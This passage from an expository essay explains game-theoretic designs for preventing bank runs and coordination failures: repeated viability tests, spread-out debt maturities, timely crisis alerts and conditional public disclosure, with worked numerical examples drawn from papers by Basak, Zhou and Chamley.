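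The second-to-last group can work this out. If the bank survives that group's withdrawals, it will pass the next test and nobody will withdraw afterwards. That group therefore faces the same calculation as the last group, whatever the value of t, and so does each earlier group, back to the first.

If each group holds 5 per cent of deposits, the chance of failure could be 5/15, so a depositor at the cut-off might be only 67 per cent sure of survival and would withdraw. In general, if readings are spread evenly over σ points and depositors need a survival probability of p to stay, each group must hold less than σ(1 − p)/p per cent of deposits.

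| Spread of readings | Certainty depositors need | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% | 24 |
| 10 points | 90% | 91 |
| 1 point | 70% | 234 |

More accurate private readings make the designer's task harder, because depositors have more reason to trust them over the test. With too few tests, the outcome may depend heavily on which equilibrium occurs. An example by Basak and Zhou with much less accurate readings and only two tests has five equilibria, and the weakest bank that survives has a strength of 0 in one and 66 in another.

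The theorem covers only equilibria in which depositors use cut-offs. Basak and Zhou leave open whether there are others.

### Why not publish everything?

No single depositor can bring in the others by complying, unlike the first of our three agents, whose choice the later agents observed. If the designer published θ and all past withdrawals, and θ was below 100, everyone withdrawing would again be an equilibrium.

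With a few large agents, full disclosure can be even worse for the designer. Suppose two speculators can attack a currency, the central bank can withstand one attack but not two, and both speculators profit if the currency falls. If the second speculator can see whether the first attacked, it will join an attack, so the first attacks. Frequent viability tests work even when agents most prefer a joint attack, though the tests may then have to be more frequent.

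The tests rely on depositors having different information. Suppose instead that they all share one reading of 60, accurate to within 5 points, and expect each other to withdraw. If the bank is still viable after 60 per cent of deposits have gone, everyone knows that θ is between 60 and 65, so another 4 per cent of withdrawals would sink it with probability 80 per cent. Using smaller groups doesn't help, because once 64.9 per cent has gone, even a tiny group can sink the bank, and earlier groups can foresee this. With private readings, the depositor at the cut-off is more optimistic than everyone she expects to withdraw, but no depositor is in that position when they all share the same reading.

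The designer could also run a single stress test with a stricter pass mark. In our example, the test would have to fail every bank with a strength below 67 to ensure that nobody withdrew from those that passed. That sacrifices many viable banks, and it requires commitment, since the designer would be tempted to pass a bank with a strength of 50 to save it. A viability test creates no such temptation, because a bank that fails it cannot be saved. Depositors still have to trust that the designer will continue the tests.

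### Spreading out debt

A borrower whose debts fall due on many different dates needs no separate viability tests, since everyone can see whether it has defaulted. On each date, the creditors whose loans mature decide whether to take their money or lend it again. Basak and Zhou show that with enough maturity dates, panic never causes creditors to refuse to renew their loans.

The number of maturity dates needed may be large. Suppose a creditor who renews earns 5 per cent interest if the borrower survives. Basak and Zhou's sufficient condition then treats creditors as if they needed to be 95 per cent sure of survival, because they risk the whole loan to earn 5 per cent. If readings are spread over 10 points, as before, meeting the condition takes more than 200 maturity dates. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the condition assumes that creditors who withdraw always get all their money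 back.

Basak and Zhou cite evidence from Choi, Hackbarth and Zechner that firms at high risk of being unable to renew their debts spread out the maturity dates. This fits the theory, but such firms might also spread them out to avoid needing a lot of cash on any one day. The borrower must choose the dates before it knows how strong it will be, because otherwise the spacing could itself signal trouble.

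### A warning worth waiting for

Depositors can usually choose when to withdraw. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, find that when they can, the designer may need only one announcement. In a version of their example, two investors in a country can each leave now, leave later, or stay. There is a 10 per cent chance that the state is bad and there will be a crisis whatever they do, and a 10 per cent chance that it is good and there will be none. Otherwise, there will be a crisis if either investor leaves.

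| Choice | Payoff in a crisis | Payoff without a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then leave | 0.95 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 2 |

An investor who expects the other to leave gets only 0.2 on average by staying, so both leaving is an equilibrium. Announcing at the start that the state isn't bad would raise that average only to 0.22.

Suppose the designer instead promises to issue an alert after the first period if a bad state or an investor's departure has made a crisis unavoidable. No investor would wait and then leave regardless of the alert, because leaving immediately is at least as good and sometimes better. An investor who waits must therefore intend to stay if there is no alert, so there will be no crisis unless the alert is issued.

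Waiting is then worth at least 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055, even if the other investor leaves at once. Leaving now is worth 1, so both wait. The alert comes only if the state is bad, and each investor gets 1.895 on average.

The designer has to include past departures in the alert. If the alert covered only the bad state, its absence would no longer guarantee safety, and an investor who expected the other investor to leave would get 0.295 by waiting and following the advice. The alert also has to come after a costly delay. Hearing an announcement at the start costs nothing, so having heard it does not reveal what an investor intends to do.

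### How soon the warning must come

Waiting is worthwhile in this example if the loss from delay is less than 0.1/0.9, the probability of the good state divided by the combined probability of the other two. In the general model, with many agents and continuous time, the designer can reduce this loss by issuing the alert sooner. Suppose foreign investors can double their money by staying if a country doesn't default when its debt matures, and they discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If each investor sees at least a 1 per cent chance that the country is safe whatever the others do, the alert has to come within about 37 days. If they see only a 0.1 per cent chance, it has to come within four days.

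A country can default only when its debt falls due, so investors risk little by waiting a short time. If a bank could fail at any minute, depositors who waited might lose their place in the queue, however soon the alert came. Basak and Zhou therefore assume, for banks, that the danger comes from a shock that hasn't arrived yet and probably won't arrive before the alert.

An investor who is sure the state isn't good may still wait if she thinks others are less sure and will wait. When private readings have normally distributed errors, some depositors are always too pessimistic to wait, so the alert reduces panic without eliminating it. Suppose staying is worth 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, withdrawing in time is worth 1, and withdrawing too late is worth nothing. Without an alert, a bank must withstand withdrawals of 50 per cent to survive. With an alert that has a 5 per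 cent chance of coming after the shock, it only needs to withstand just under 5 per cent.

Basak and Zhou compare the alert to the 2009 US bank stress tests, which regulators announced in February, publishing the results in May. Several studies judged those tests effective, and one author Basak and Zhou cite thinks European regulators ran theirs too late. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, since regulators were doing much else to calm the markets.

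The designer must avoid false alarms, because an alert makes everyone leave and can cause the crisis it predicts. Occasional failures to warn do less harm if they are rare enough that investors still find it worthwhile to wait for the alert. If investors receive news from other sources, the designer needs to promise another alert soon after each piece of news.

The argument also requires that leaving be irreversible. If investors could return, they might all leave at once and plan to come back if there was no alert, and their departure could itself trigger the alert. The method doesn't help a designer who wants people to take an irreversible action, such as investing in a new industry. It also doesn't suit a designer who wants to delay an unavoidable crisis, because everyone leaves as soon as the alert comes.

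### Silence backed by a promise

In the main model of *Informational Puts*, agents can change their minds only at random moments. *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* (Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira, 2020) surveys models of this kind without a designer. If the state is fixed and known, there can be one equilibrium in which everyone who gets a chance complies and another in which everyone refuses. Frankel and Pauzner showed that if small random shocks keep changing the state, only one equilibrium remains, though not necessarily the one a designer would want.

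Suppose each agent can revise its action about once a month. Its gain from complying is the share of agents who comply, plus 1 if the state is good, minus 0.8. Everyone sees that share and has the same belief about the state, and we ignore discounting. If half the agents comply now, the average share until an agent's next chance to revise is 75 per cent if everyone who gets a chance complies, and 25 per cent if everyone refuses. An agent therefore complies whatever the others do if the probability of the good state is above 55 per cent, and refuses whatever they do if it is below 5 per cent. Between those probabilities, it does what it expects the others to do.

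The designer's policy is to say nothing as long as agents comply. If the share who comply is noticeably lower than it should be, the designer runs a public test that is very likely to raise the belief in the good state slightly but has a small chance of lowering it a lot.

Suppose the belief is 54 per cent and agents start to refuse. If the share of compliers falls to 49 per cent, the designer runs a test that raises the belief to 56 per cent with probability 12/13 and otherwise lowers it to 30 per cent. At 56 per cent, complying is best whatever others do, so an agent choosing now can be 92 per cent sure that others will soon be complying again. Even if everyone refused after bad news, the average share of compliers would be about 70 per cent, so complying gains the agent about 0.7 + 0.54 − 0.8 = 0.44. The agent therefore complies, as does everyone else who gets a chance to choose, and the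 designer never has to run the test.

At a belief of 52.5 per cent, the same kind of test would probably raise the belief to 54.5 per cent. Since agents comply at 54.5 per cent, they also comply at 52.5 per cent. We can repeat this argument for lower and lower beliefs. Near 5 per cent the steps have to be smaller, because bad news can't lower the belief much without making everyone refuse, and good news must then be even weaker to remain likely. *Informational Puts* proves that the argument still reaches every belief above 5 per cent.

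So at any such belief, everyone complies at the first opportunity in every equilibrium, which is the best outcome a designer could get. But in simultaneous games, a designer who guards against the worst equilibrium usually gets less.

If the belief starts below 5 per cent, the designer has to disclose something immediately. A test can have an almost 40 per cent chance of raising the belief from 2 per cent to just above 5 per cent. If the designer waits until the share of compliers has fallen to 30 per cent, agents need a belief of 15 per cent before they will comply, and the chance of reaching it is only 13 per cent.

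### Would the designer really run the test?

The designer has no reason to break its promise here, because agents still comply under the same policy if the test lowers the belief from 54 to 30 per cent, so running the test loses it nothing. A designer who promised a single listener good information later often had a reason to break that promise.

This is why the bad news must be inconclusive. A test that could prove the state bad would be a better deterrent, because with probability 96 per cent it would raise the belief that the state is good from 54 to 56 per cent. But in the other 4 per cent of cases everyone would refuse for good, so the designer would prefer not to run the test if agents did start refusing. Agents would know this, so the threat would not be credible.

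Above the 5 per cent limit, the designer doesn't need to commit to reporting the result truthfully, as long as agents expect a truthful report. But there is always another equilibrium in which agents ignore the report.

The policy needs agents to revise their actions at different times. If they could all revise at any moment, they could all drop out together before the designer could respond. How often they revise doesn't matter.

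The main model has so many agents that chance doesn't affect how many can revise at once. With a finite number, the share of compliers may fall short just because few agents got a chance to act, so the designer sometimes runs the test although nobody has refused. The policy still works for large populations, but the bound on the gap between the best and worst equilibrium shrinks slowly. It is proportional to one over the ninth root of the number of agents, so halving it takes 512 times as many agents. The designer also has to measure the share accurately. In our example, the designer reacts to a fall of one percentage point, which wouldn't be reliable if the count was often off by two points.

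The proof assumes that all agents have the same payoffs. *Informational Puts* conjectures, but doesn't prove, that differences in payoffs would make the designer's task easier, since they tend to remove equilibria in games with complementarity. A more serious worry is how much reasoning the policy requires. At a belief of 30 per cent, our example needs about 17 steps, compared with two for the alert, and each of the 17 is about how people would react to a test that nobody expects to see.

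| | Viability tests | Timely alert | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When agents act | At fixed times | When they choose | At random times, repeatedly |
| Can they undo an attack? | No | No | Yes, at their next chance |
| What they know about the state | Different private readings | Anything that leaves them in doubt | The same as everyone else |
| What the designer discloses if nobody attacks a sound bank | A series of passes | That there is no alert | Nothing, unless beliefs start too low |

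### When waiting hurts

The alert works because people lose little by waiting. When the designer wants people to act, this can have the opposite effect. *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a project that succeeds if enough people invest in it. Each person has a private signal of how many investors the project needs, and can invest now or later but can't withdraw. Before the second period, everyone learns only whether early investment reached a certain level.

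Suppose investing costs 0.5 and returns 1 if the project succeeds, and the announcement reveals whether at least 20 per cent of people have invested. Their formulas then give the following results:

| Option to wait | The project succeeds if it needs at most |
|---|---|
| None | 50% of people |
| Later payoffs are worth half as much | 80% of people |
| Later payoffs are worth 95% as much | 12% of people |

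When late payoffs are much lower than early ones, confident people invest early, partly because they expect the announcement to bring in others. When the difference is small, many of them wait for the announcement too. If the announcement is good, the project already has enough investors, so those who waited contribute nothing to its success. A project that needs 30 per cent of people to invest would have succeeded without the option to wait, but now fails because too few invest early. In our example, waiting starts to do harm when late payoffs are worth more than 75 per cent of early ones.

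Faster reactions removed delay in Gale's investment game, which has a fixed number of players. But here, as with the depositors, no one is large enough to prompt the others to follow.

This kind of delay would help a central bank defend its currency, since the people waiting are speculators. Chamley and Zhou consider an attack that costs a speculator 10 per cent of the possible gain and becomes noticeable when 10 per cent of speculators have joined. If waiting costs little, the currency is safe with reserves that can withstand an attack by about 10 per cent of speculators, compared with 90 per cent if everyone had to decide at once. They also cite an experiment by Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger in which the option to delay made it easier for people to coordinate on not investing and harder to coordinate on investing.

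A designer who wants investment may be able to fix the problem by announcing a smaller milestone. If later payoffs are worth 95 per cent as much as earlier ones, and the announcement reveals whether 4 per cent of people have invested rather than 20 per cent, the project can succeed even if it needs about 81 per cent of people to invest. The early investors no longer have to be enough for the project to succeed, because news that the milestone has been reached comes while the project still needs more people. This remedy is less reliable when people's private readings are very similar, because Chamley and Zhou find that there may then be no stable equilibrium in which people use simple cut-offs.
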